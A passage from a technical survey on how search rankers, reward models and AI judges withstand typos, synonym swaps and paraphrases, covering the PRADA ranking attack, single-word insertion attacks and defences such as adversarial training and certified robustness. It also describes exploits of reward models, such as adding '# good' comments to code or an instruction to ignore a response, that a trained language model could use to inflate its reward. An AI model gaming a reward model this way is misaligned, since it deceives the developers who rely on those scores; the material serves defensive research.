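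Kotte's queries were well formed, so the experiment measures how rewriting affects clean queries, not how well it repairs typos. As a rough calculation, if 13% of queries contain a typo, as at Walmart, and a typo lowers a strong modern retriever's score by 12%, the upper end of the range for GTE, Linq and Qwen3 on MS MARCO, then perfect repair would raise the average score by about 1.6%. If rewriting also lowered the score on the remaining queries by 9%, as on FiQA, that would reduce the average by 7.8%. For such a retriever, a prompt that only fixes spelling is safer than a general rewrite.

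## Training against worst-case synonym swaps

People mistype queries by accident, but web page authors sometimes reword their pages deliberately to rank higher. They can repeat the words of a popular query many times, but readers and spam filters notice this easily. Replacing a few words with synonyms that raise the ranker's score is harder to notice. The page still reads normally and means roughly the same thing, so its rank should not change.

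Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, named this the word substitution ranking attack. The exact definition used here comes from a follow-up by the same group, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. A document d has M words, and every word w has a fixed synonym set S(w), which includes w itself. The attacker may replace at most a fraction δ of the words, each with a member of its own set:

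allowed versions of d = { d′ : d′ differs from d in at most δ · M words, and each new word belongs to the old word's synonym set }

The attacker wants an allowed version d′ of document d with f(q, d′) > f(q, d), where f(q, d) is the ranker's score for d on query q. If δ, the fraction of words that may change, is 0.05, the author of a 100-word page may change up to five words.

### How an attacker finds the swaps

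PRADA is a search method for an attacker who, like an ordinary website owner, sees only the order of the results. In outline, it has four steps:

1. The attacker sends many queries to the search engine and trains a substitute ranker on the results, treating the top result as relevant.
2. The substitute shows which words of the target page affect its score most.
3. For each of these words, the attacker lists synonyms with the help of counter-fitted vectors and picks the one that looks most useful.
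4. The attacker puts the synonym into the page, checks the page's new rank in the real search engine, and keeps the swap only if the rank improved.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a BERT cross-encoder that re-ranked 100 candidates for each of 200 MS MARCO queries. They attacked nine texts per query, one from each block of ten ranks between 11 and 100, and counted any rise in rank as a success. One test used whole web documents averaging 1,129 words, and the other used passages averaging 58 words.

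| Method | Success, documents | Words changed | Success, passages | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 91.4% | 7.8% |
| PRADA, synonyms picked without the substitute's guidance | 94.7% | 4.0% | 90.2% | 7.8% |
| PRADA without the synonym list and the rank check | 39.6% | 4.5% | 47.8% | 8.5% |
| Nearest-word swaps of the document's most distinctive words | 43.8% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 24.5% |
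| Repeating the query's words | 93.1% | 12.8% | 99.5% | 24.0% |

PRADA changed only four or five words per passage on average. Most of its success seems to come from trial and error, because it did almost as well when step 3 picked synonyms with no guidance. Swapping distinctive words for their nearest neighbours, with no check on the result, did far worse even though it changed three times as many words.

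These figures count a rise of one place the same as a rise of fifty, but the typical rise is not small. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) reran PRADA with full access to the ranker. With a BERT ranker, the attacked passages rose by an average of 18 places on TREC DL'19 and 20 on TREC DL'20. The attack was less effective against a T5 cross-encoder, with success rates of 70% and 60% and average rises of 12 and 7 places.

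The swaps are hard to spot. Three annotators judged 85% of PRADA's documents to be unaltered, compared with 88% of the real originals and 6% of the documents with repeated query words. At its most lenient setting, a spam detector flagged 7% of PRADA's documents and 81% of those with repeated words. But the annotators gave PRADA's documents only 1.37 out of 2 for keeping the original meaning, where 2 means full agreement and 1 means a reader can still make out the original information. Some of the successful attacks therefore probably changed what the document was about, and in those cases a new rank is not clearly a mistake.

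### Why random swaps are a poor defence

Augmentation with random synonym swaps is the obvious defence, but it can't feasibly cover more than a tiny fraction of a text's possible versions. A page with ten replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions, since each word can also stay unchanged. Capping the number of swaps doesn't help much with longer texts. For a 58-word passage with four synonyms per word, there are more than 10²⁷ ways to make exactly 20 swaps. Wu and colleagues added two random versions of each document to the training data.

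Random synonym swaps also tend to change a page's score less than the swaps an attacker chooses. Suppose each synonym raises or lowers the score by 0.1 with equal probability, and the effects add up. Ten random swaps mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by about 0.3 in either direction. An attacker who can try four synonyms for each word will find a helpful one for about 15 words out of 16, so targeting ten words raises the score by about 0.94 on average. A ranker can therefore learn to handle random swaps and still be vulnerable to an attacker's.

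Random augmentation helps somewhat, since it teaches the ranker that synonyms are often interchangeable. In a test by Wu and colleagues, it lowered PRADA's success rate from 96.7% to 57.0% on documents and from 91.4% to 64.6% on passages.

### Perturbation-invariant adversarial training

Plain adversarial training adds documents that an attack has altered to the training data, with their labels unchanged. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, argue that this mixes two goals that developers should handle separately. They split a ranker's error under attack into two parts:

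robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of documents the ranker misplaces on clean text. The boundary error is the share it ranks correctly but that some allowed swap would push across the boundary to a neighbouring position. If a ranker misplaces 30 of 100 documents, and an attacker can move 25 of the other 70, the robust error is 30% + 25% = 55%. Ordinary training reduces only the natural error, so a ranker can be excellent on clean text and still easy to attack.

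Reducing the boundary error directly would require the true position of every document, and most documents have no relevance label. Liu and colleagues therefore prove an upper bound that needs no labels:

boundary error ≤ share of documents whose position changes under some allowed swap

A ranker whose order never changes under allowed swaps has a boundary error of zero. This property, which they call perturbation invariance, says nothing about whether the order is right, so the training loss needs both parts:

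loss = λ · natural loss + (1 − λ) · adversarial loss

The natural loss is the usual ranking loss on labelled, clean text. The adversarial loss compares the ranker's output for a clean list of candidates with its output for the same list after PRADA has altered some of them. This resembles Self-Teaching, except that PRADA alters documents instead of queries and searches for word swaps instead of adding random typos.

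Liu and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the difference. The first is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. They suspect that it is too mild when one document jumps from the bottom to the top and all the others slip by one place, since the order of the others stays the same. The other two, ListNet and ListMLE, work with the order of the whole list. ListMLE is the simpler one:

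adversarial loss = −Σⱼ log( exp(s′ⱼ) / Σ_{k ≥ j} exp(s′ₖ) )

Here s′ⱼ is the post-attack score of the document that ranked j-th before the attack. Each term depends on how likely that document is to outrank every document that used to rank below it. If documents A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1, the loss is 0.72. If an attacker raises C's score to 2.5, past B, the loss rises to 1.65, and training pushes C back down. A document that jumps over many others adds to the loss once for each of them, so the loss penalizes large jumps heavily.

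For training, Liu and colleagues attacked ten non-relevant passages for each of 100,000 queries, a million attacks in total, with up to 20 swaps per passage. They list the time this takes as a limitation. They then attacked nine passages for each of 1,000 test queries. The table shows the results for a BERT cross-encoder. The drop rate is calculated from the two MRR@10 scores.

| Training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, attacked | Drop rate | Attack success |
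|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 16% | 92.1% |
| Random synonym augmentation | 0.371 | 0.332 | 11% | 63.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 8% | 55.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant, KL | 0.386 | 0.369 | 5% | 41.2% |
| Perturbation-invariant, ListNet | 0.389 | 0.373 | 4% | 36.1% |
| Perturbation-invariant, ListMLE | 0.391 | 0.371 | 5% | 38.3% |

Random augmentation and plain adversarial training both made the ranker more robust but lowered its performance on clean text, by about 3% and 2% respectively. Typo augmentation did not lower clean-text performance. One likely reason is that synonym swaps make more of the labels wrong than typos do.

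The perturbation-invariant versions were the most robust and also scored slightly higher than the standard ranker on clean text. Liu and colleagues credit the unlabelled documents, which give the ranker more to learn from. The same ordering held for two other rankers, an older neural model and a BERT variant pre-trained specifically for search.

The choice of λ also involves a trade-off between robustness and clean ranking. When Liu and colleagues varied λ between 0.2 and 0.8, high values made the ranker much easier to attack and barely improved clean ranking, while low values noticeably hurt clean ranking and added little robustness. The results in the table use 0.5. In their 2025 study of how dense retrievers scale, Liu and colleagues describe the same pattern as a frontier. For a fixed model and dataset, the best training methods lie on a curve where robustness improves only if clean quality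 falls. Most common methods lie below the curve because they favour one side too much. The researchers adjusted the weights given to clean quality and robustness at every training step, according to the model's distance from the curve. Within a certain range, this made scaling up to 2.5 times more efficient than with standard training.

Even the best version, the perturbation-invariant ranker, lost to 36% of the attacks, and the test used the same attack as the training. That attack, PRADA, is also a short search. It tests one synonym for each of at most 20 words in a passage, so it looks at about 20 versions. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, run attacks of up to 512 steps with 256 candidates each, or up to about 131,000 versions per text. They found that smaller budgets can make a ranker look misleadingly robust.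 A longer search would probably beat the perturbation-invariant ranker more often.

Tamber and colleagues also use a cheaper training loss. It penalises the ranker only when an edited text outscores its original:

penalty = max(0, s(q, d′) − s(q, d))²

They make each edited text in a single step instead of running a full attack. The penalty does not apply to edits that lower the score, which is reasonable when the threat is an author trying to raise a document's rank. They report that this kind of training can also improve ranking on clean text.

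### Certified top-K robustness

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a ranker will withstand a better search for harmful swaps. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for a proof that no allowed swap can seriously harm the ranking. They protect only the top of the list, which gets most of the clicks. They cite an estimate that 36.4% of users click the first result and 2.2% click the tenth. A ranker is certified top-K robust for a query if no document below rank K can enter the top K through any allowed swaps.

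Their method, CertDR, replaces the ranker's score, which lies between 0 and 1, with an average over many random versions of the document:

f̄(q, d) = average of f(q, R) over random versions R of d

A program makes each random version of a text by replacing every word with a random member of its perturbation set, which contains some of the word's nearest synonyms. An attacker's swap changes the average over these versions only slightly, because the program would have swapped the word at random anyway.

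Suppose the perturbation set of "fast" is fast, quick, rapid and swift, and the set of "quick" is quick, fast, rapid and speedy. The sets share three of their four words. If an attacker changes "fast" to "quick", three quarters of the random versions of the new page are equally likely versions of the old one, so they add the same amount to both pages' average scores. The remaining quarter can score at most 1 each, so the swap can raise the average by at most 0.25 for any ranker.

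With several swaps, the overlaps multiply. For E = δ · M allowed swaps, the bound is

f̄(q, d′) ≤ f̄(q, d) + o_d, where o_d = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · o_E

Each o is the overlap between a word's perturbation set and that of its least similar synonym, and the product uses the E words with the smallest overlaps. No document below rank K has a higher average than the one at rank K + 1, so a single comparison settles the question for the whole list:

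f̄(q, document at rank K) − f̄(q, document at rank K + 1) > largest o_d below rank K

If the two documents score 0.90 and 0.60, the gap of 0.30 rules out an attack with one swap at an overlap of 0.75, which could add 0.25. It does not rule out an attack with two such swaps, which could add 0.44. Wu and colleagues set δ to 1, so the attacker may change every word. Even if each of the 58 words in an average passage had an overlap of 0.99, the necessary gap would be 0.44.

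Computing the exact average would require scoring every possible version, so CertDR estimates it from 1,000 random ones. It allows 0.086 for sampling error and issues the certificate with 95% confidence, although the bound itself is exact.

The table shows the share of 200 queries for which BERT earned a certificate.

| K | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 15.0% |
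| 10 | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.0% |

The method therefore couldn't prove robustness for at least 84% of queries. The bound assumes the worst possible ranker, so an attack might not succeed on all of them. Wu and colleagues show that no tighter bound is possible without more information about the ranker.

Averaging also lowers ranking quality on clean documents. BERT's MRR@10 fell from 0.443 to 0.226 because BERT had never trained on texts with so many random synonyms. Training it on such texts beforehand raised the score to 0.364, still 18% below the original. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, CertDR had the lowest MRR@10 of the defences on clean passages, at 0.320, compared with 0.383 for standard training and 0.371 for random augmentation.

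Wu and colleagues also ran PRADA against CertDR. The attack succeeded 40.0% of the time on documents and 57.4% on passages, compared with 57.0% and 64.6% after random augmentation. But the augmentation figures cover all lists, while the CertDR figures cover only lists with a certificate. Only six document lists (3.0% of 200, with K = 10) and 30 passage lists (15.0% of 200, with K = 5) had one. These lists also have the clearest gap between ranks K and K + 1, so the comparison favours CertDR.

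The successful attacks on these lists do not contradict the certificate, which only rules out entry into the top K. An attack that moves a document from rank 60 to rank 50 still counts as a success. The certificate also allows the top K documents to change order among themselves.

### What the certificate assumes

The proof covers only swaps from the fixed synonym sets, which the defender has to know in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uses a different thesaurus. It also doesn't cover added words, because the definition compares the two texts word by word.

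Karmakar and colleagues attack rankers by inserting a single word into a passage, the one whose vector is closest to the average of the query's word vectors. With access to the ranker's internals, they tried the 20 most promising positions and kept the best one. On BERT, this raised the passage's rank in 91% of attempts on TREC DL'19 and 87% on TREC DL'20, by 13 and 9 places on average. On the T5 cross-encoder, it worked in 65% and 59% of attempts. Without that access, putting the word at the start of the passage still worked in 44% to 57% of attempts. Passages at ranks 40 to 80 were the easiest to move.

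The proof also assumes a fixed query, so it does not cover typos or synonym swaps in the query. It requires every word to have a perturbation set as large as those of its synonyms, which the defender can ensure when building the sets.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces a random selection of the document's words with blanks, so it needs no synonym list. It scores many such copies and averages the results. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many copies will contain few or none of the changed words. BERT learned to handle blanks in pre-training, so masking should harm clean ranking less than random synonyms do. With 60% of the words hidden, MRR@10 on clean MS MARCO passages was 0.341, compared with 0.343 for the same ranker without the defence and 0.319 for CertDR.

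The next table shows how often two attacks succeeded against the top ten results on TREC DL'19. The "Query words" attack inserts the query's words at the start of the passage.

| BERT ranker | PRADA | Query words |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Adversarial training on shifted word vectors | 38.1% | 73.8% |
| Adversarial training on inserted trigger phrases | 31.0% | 57.1% |
| 30% of words hidden | 38.1% | 64.3% |
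| 60% of words hidden | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% of words hidden | 23.8% | 11.9% |

Hiding 60% of the words was no better than adversarial training against synonym swaps. Its clear advantage was against inserted query words, which a synonym-based proof does not cover. The collection has only 43 queries, so differences of a few points mean little.

*RobustMask* also reports certificates at K = 10 for 58% of queries, against 9.5% for CertDR, but its proof contains an error. The allowance for an attack should be the probability that at least one changed word stays visible, multiplied by the average score in those cases. The published formula also multiplies by the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words. For a ten-word text with four visible words and one changed word, the correct allowance at an average score of 0.5 is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The extra factor of 1/210 reduces it to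 about 0.001, so almost any score gap between two documents would be enough for a certificate. The attack results do not depend on this formula.

### Rankers built on large language models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT-sized cross-encoders, and the few results on larger models mostly concern other attacks. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite pages step by step. It found that RankLLM, a ranker built on a large language model, resisted attacks better than two smaller neural rankers, though not completely. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) moved chosen items up the lists of re-rankers built on large language models by adding optimised text to the item descriptions rather than swapping synonyms.

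In the planted-passage test by Li and colleagues, the attack never worked against GTE, even with full access to the model. Passages optimised against one model worked against another less than 1% of the time. But replacing one query word with a synonym lowered GTE's score on MS MARCO by more than a fifth, so a model's resistance to planted passages isn't evidence that it resists synonym swaps.

Attackers may also be moving away from synonyms. *VerTox* (2026) notes that repeated word substitution can make a text less fluent, so that a simple filter for improbable wording catches it. It instead trains language models to write the misleading passages. None of these studies trains a ranker built on a large language model against worst-case synonym swaps, so it is unknown whether the fall in attack success from 92% to 36% would carry over to such models.

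## Reward models that rank AI responses

Someone writing a web page has to search for words that a ranker scores too highly. Training a language model on a reward model's scores does this search automatically, because it reinforces whatever raises the score.

### How scoring errors reach the trained system

A developer can improve a language model's output without further training by best-of-n selection, which means generating n responses to a prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. This also selects for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the quality of the responses varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation that depends only on the wording. If both follow a bell curve, the top response out of 64 scores on average about 3.3 points above the mean, but only half of that lead comes from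 quality, and the rest from wording that the reward model overrates. If the errors were half as large, the gain in quality would rise from about 1.7 points to 2.1.

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over many steps, and the language model can start producing text unlike any in the reward model's training data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that reward models trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss generalise poorly to such inputs.

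*Reward Auditor* (2025), which presents a method for testing reward models, notes that well-trained language models rarely make typos, but that their responses to the same prompt vary a lot in form and expression. Typos therefore mostly affect the prompts that users write, while differences in wording mostly affect the responses.

### Ten reward models on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by changing the response pairs of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Nine of the changes use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a random web link. Ten imitate natural noise, including typos, paraphrases and errors from speech recognition. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

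The tests covered ten of the best public reward models as of December 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven score each response. The other three, the two Skywork-Critic models and the Self-taught Evaluator, read both responses and pick the better one.

The table gives the results for two kinds of typo (letter swaps in 50% of the words and random letters in 30%) and for paraphrases written by Llama-3-70B. All three changes apply to the prompt and both responses, but not to mathematics or code. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy, and a negative loss is a gain.

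| Reward model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Loss, swapped letters | Loss, random letters | Loss, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2 | 3 billion | 90.2% | 8.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| GRM-Llama3 | 8 billion | 89.9% | 10.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 90.5% | 6.4 | 5.1 | 15.6 |
| URM-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 3.3 | 2.4 | 11.1 |
| QRM-Llama3.1 | 8 billion | 75.0% | −4.8 | −4.4 | 9.7 |
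| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 88.2% | 11.7 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 83.0% | 17.2 | 19.0 | 14.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 8 billion | 89.3% | 4.8 | 5.2 | 11.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 70 billion | 91.8% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Self-taught Evaluator | 70 billion | 90.7% | 7.6 | 6.3 | 14.9 |

Paraphrases lowered accuracy the most, by 12.1 points on average. Typos had smaller effects even though they changed so many words. Swapped letters lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, random letters by 6.3, inserted letters and adjacent keys by about 5 each, and deleted letters by 3.4. One likely reason is that typos affect both responses similarly, so much of the effect cancels out when the model compares them. Responses are also much longer than search queries, so more words remain intact.

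Some of the paraphrase loss may come from changes in meaning rather than weaknesses in the reward models. Wu and colleagues checked the changed texts by hand only on a small scale and do not guarantee that the meaning stayed the same. In many pairs the rejected response has a subtle flaw, and a paraphrase could remove it or add a new flaw to the chosen response. Paraphrase is the closest the benchmark comes to testing single synonym swaps.

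Typos raised the accuracy of QRM-Llama3.1 by 4 to 5 points, and adding meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" raised it by 12.9 points. QRM's rankings of unmodified text may depend on some misleading surface feature that these changes disrupt.

### Reward model size

Small and large reward models lost similar amounts of accuracy. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 14.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, by 11.9 on average for the five 8-billion-parameter models, and by 12.4 for the two 70-billion-parameter models. The model with the largest typo losses has 27 billion parameters. In search, by contrast, larger versions of the same retriever were generally more robust to typos.

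The two Skywork-Critic models are easier to compare because they come from the same series. The 70-billion-parameter version is almost nine times as large as the 8-billion-parameter one, but it lost only 1.5 points less to paraphrasing and 0.9 points less to swapped letters.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that judge whether a robot carried out a written instruction. Many general-purpose vision-language models changed their judgement when the instruction was reworded. Two dedicated reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were much more stable. The study concludes that scale alone is not enough and that training specifically for reward prediction matters.

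### Changes that a trained system could exploit

The worst results came from changes designed to mislead. In one test, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct Python program and "# good" after every line of the incorrect one, which doesn't affect what either program does. The ten models' accuracy on these pairs fell from 70–99% to 10–63%, and eight of them did worse than guessing. A language model trained with such a reward model could raise its score by adding comments that praise its code.

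Formatting had a similar effect in mathematics. In RewardBench, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from 95.3% to 72.7%.

These weaknesses also affect which reward model a developer would choose. Among the seven models that output scores, the one with the best clean accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes hardly affected accuracy but moved the raw scores a lot. That may be harmless when the scores only order two responses, but it could destabilise reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves.

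### Two ways to train on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model more robust. They trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with quality scores. For every response y to a prompt x, Llama-3-70B generated a paraphrase ỹ. In the formulas below, RM is the reward model's score and t is the target score.

Augmentation treats the paraphrase as a further example with the same target:

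loss = (RM(x, y) − t)² + (RM(x, ỹ) − t)²

Consistency training instead penalises any difference between the two scores:

loss = (RM(x, y) − t)² + α · (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty and was 10 in the main experiments. The penalty uses the same idea as the consistency losses for search queries, but applies it to single scores instead of query vectors or lists of passages.

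Suppose the target is 4, and the reward model gives the original response 4.1 and the paraphrase 3.0.

- augmentation: (4.1 − 4)² + (3.0 − 4)² = 0.01 + 1.00 = 1.01
- consistency training: (4.1 − 4)² + 10 · (4.1 − 3.0)² = 0.01 + 12.10 = 12.11

If the reward model instead gives both versions 3.0, the augmentation loss rises to 2.00 because both scores are now wrong. The consistency loss falls to 1.00 because the scores agree. Consistency training therefore favors the matching scores, even though the original response's score is less accurate.

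The formula also lacks the stop-gradient that Self-Teaching uses. If the original response scores 4.1 and the paraphrase scores 3.0, the penalty pushes the original's score down as strongly as it pushes the paraphrase's score up. This could make the reward model less accurate on clean text.

### Results of the two objectives

The table compares both methods with standard training on the four parts of RewardBench. In Chat Hard, the differences between responses are subtle. Safety tests whether the model ranks appropriate refusals higher, and Reasoning covers code and mathematics. The "Changed" column averages over the reWordBench changes, and the last column covers paraphrases only. Drops are in percentage points.

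| Part | Training | Clean | Changed | Drop | Drop, paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| | Consistency | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
| | Consistency | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
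| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| | Consistency | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| | Consistency | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 |

Consistency training had the smallest drop in accuracy from clean to changed text in all four parts, and it roughly halved the drop on Chat and Chat Hard. On Chat, it reduced the drop by 7.4 points, but only 4.3 of those points came from higher accuracy on changed text. The other 3.1 came from lower accuracy on clean text. On Chat Hard, more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on clean text.

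On Safety, the whole reduction came from lower clean accuracy. Even on changed text, the consistency-trained model scored 73.1%, against 75.3% for the standard model. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. However, it has no explicit code or mathematics examples either, and accuracy on changed text improved in those categories.

They also argue that accuracy on changed text better reflects real quality, since a model can score well on the original benchmark by exploiting its quirks. This argument is strong for public models whose developers compete on RewardBench, but weaker for the paper's own three models. Those share a starting point and a training set, so their loss of 3 to 6 points on clean Chat and Safety pairs is probably a real drop in quality.

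Paraphrase training clearly reduced the drop caused by paraphrasing on Chat and Safety, but barely reduced it on Chat Hard and Reasoning. Most of the overall gain came from changes other than paraphrasing.

α controls the trade-off. Wu and colleagues tested six values of it on inputs altered by putting the chosen response in front of the prompt, followed by an instruction to ignore it.

| α | Clean accuracy | Changed accuracy |
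|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 72.0% |

Without the penalty, the distraction made the reward model much less accurate than guessing. Setting α to 20 raised accuracy on the changed text by almost 44 points and lowered accuracy on clean text by about 5. The best α differed by type of change, and 10 was a compromise.

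### Effects on the trained system

A better reward model should lead to better responses from the system that uses it. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared the standard reward model with the consistency-trained one in best-of-n selection, with 64 responses per prompt. They used the 2,985 prompts from RewardBench and 3,000 from UltraFeedback. In a third test, they fine-tuned the language model on the selected responses, then took a single response per prompt.

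Llama-3-70B then compared the two responses and picked the better one. The responses chosen with the consistency-trained reward model won in up to 59% of cases. But Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases, so its judgement was not fully independent. The published version of the study adds a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which also favoured the consistency-trained model overall.

AI judges tend to prefer longer responses. To control for this, Wu and colleagues kept only the pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs per test. The table shows how often the consistency-trained model won.

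| Test | Judge: Llama-3-70B | Judge: Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, RewardBench prompts | 58% | 50% |
| Best of 64, UltraFeedback prompts | 57% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned model, RewardBench prompts | 52% | 47% |

They conclude that the advantage survives the length control. But with Qwen as the judge, the three results average about 50%, which is no advantage. With so few pairs, a result can easily be off by 3 to 5 points, so only Llama's first two figures suggest a real difference. The study had no human judges.

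### Later training methods

A paraphrase can change the quality of a response by accident, and then training the reward model to give both versions the same score teaches it something false. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called Crome that avoids paraphrases. It adds two kinds of training pair:

- A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. The better version gets the higher rank.
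- The program takes two responses and attaches them to an unrelated prompt. Neither answers it, so the pair gets the label "tie", whatever the difference in style or length.

The loss for a tie depends on Δ, the difference between the two scores, where σ(Δ) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins:

tie loss = −½ · ( log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) )

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a difference of 1 and 1.55 for a difference of 3.

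The benchmark was not yet public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with 23 of its changes. In one experiment with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Crome raised average accuracy on the changed text from 60.0% to 67.9%. It also raised accuracy on the clean text of RewardBench from 80.6% to 85.2%, whereas the consistency training of Wu and colleagues lowered it. The gap between clean and changed text therefore narrowed by only about 3 points, and more than half of the gain on changed text reflects a generally better reward model.

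Ties between a response and its paraphrase also improved on training without ties, as did the other kinds of tie, but ties that used unrelated prompts gave the best clean accuracy. Rewriting the rejected response to have the content of the chosen one while keeping its own style did best on reWordBench.

In best-of-n selection with GPT-4 as the judge, Crome's choices beat those of a standard reward model 28% to 14% with 4 responses per prompt, and 45% to 22% with 32. The rest were ties, probably because both reward models often picked the same response. Crome won about 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties in both cases, so its lead was wider with 32 responses because there were fewer ties.

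*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) presents REFORM, a method closer to training against worst-case swaps. REFORM searches for variants of a response that belong in the same class as the original but that the reward model scores inconsistently, then fine-tunes the model on a small number of these failures. On two preference datasets, with models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B, it improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average without reducing quality on familiar data.

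### AI judges

An AI judge is a general language model prompted to rank or grade responses, without special training as a reward model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the AI judge GPT-4o lost about 7 points of accuracy to paraphrases and 3 to 4 points to the various typos, less than most of the trained reward models. It lost 9 points when letters were replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets, while the ten other models lost 20 to 39.

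More recent judges can be even steadier. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 3,822 short responses to questions that invite a stereotype. One question describes two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked the stamina. The judges decided whether each response named one of the two people or neither. The researchers then put typos into about 30% of the words and counted how often the verdict changed.

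| Judge | Released | Verdicts changed | From neither to one person | From one person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | June 2026 | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |

Fewer verdicts changed with newer judges. Size probably matters less than age, because Gemma 4 has only 12 billion parameters and was as steady as GPT-5.4. Four judges are too few to separate the effects of age, size and developer.

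The errors also mostly turned neutral verdicts into verdicts for one person. Typos did this to 11% of the roughly 2,100 responses that Llama had initially judged neutral. Of the roughly 1,700 responses for which it had named someone, typos changed only 0.1% to neutral. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict requires weighing the whole text, whereas a fragment can be enough to pick a side. But typos also affected the names of the two people, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a judge matched a misspelled name to the wrong option.

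If a company measures bias in its chatbot with an old or small judge, typos would therefore inflate the measured bias, not just add noise. If the judge compares two responses, the same weakness could systematically favour one side.

Synonym swaps can also reduce the accuracy of AI judges more than typos do. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to grade students' short answers to science questions against a reference answer. Automatic synonym swaps lowered its accuracy more than any other change they tried, including typos. Paraphrasing had almost no effect, whereas in the reward model results it did much more damage than typos. One possible reason is that a grader with a reference answer only has to recognise the content, while a reward model also weighs style. In two cases that Deng and colleagues examined, the synonym swap had changed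 the meaning or broken the grammar, so the lower grade was partly justified.

Replacing a phrase in the judge's instructions with a synonym can also change its verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku judged an AI agent that tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Haiku's verdict was "unsafe" when the policy used the words "must not", but "safe" when it used "is prohibited from". The paper attributes this to Haiku having memorised policy templates that link certain verbs to certain verdicts, but one case can't establish this or show how common such reversals are.

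*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is a set of tests for AI judges. It includes paraphrases and layout changes, which should not change the score, and rewrites that reverse the meaning, which should change it.

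## How far the gains from augmentation transfer

A ranker trained on artificial typos also does better on real ones, though the gain is smaller. This training helps little, if at all, on reworded or reordered queries. But the reward models that Wu and colleagues trained on paraphrases also lost less accuracy under many changes absent from their training data. How far robustness transfers seems to depend on how varied the training changes are and, to a large extent, on how the experimenters measure it.

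### From artificial typos to real ones

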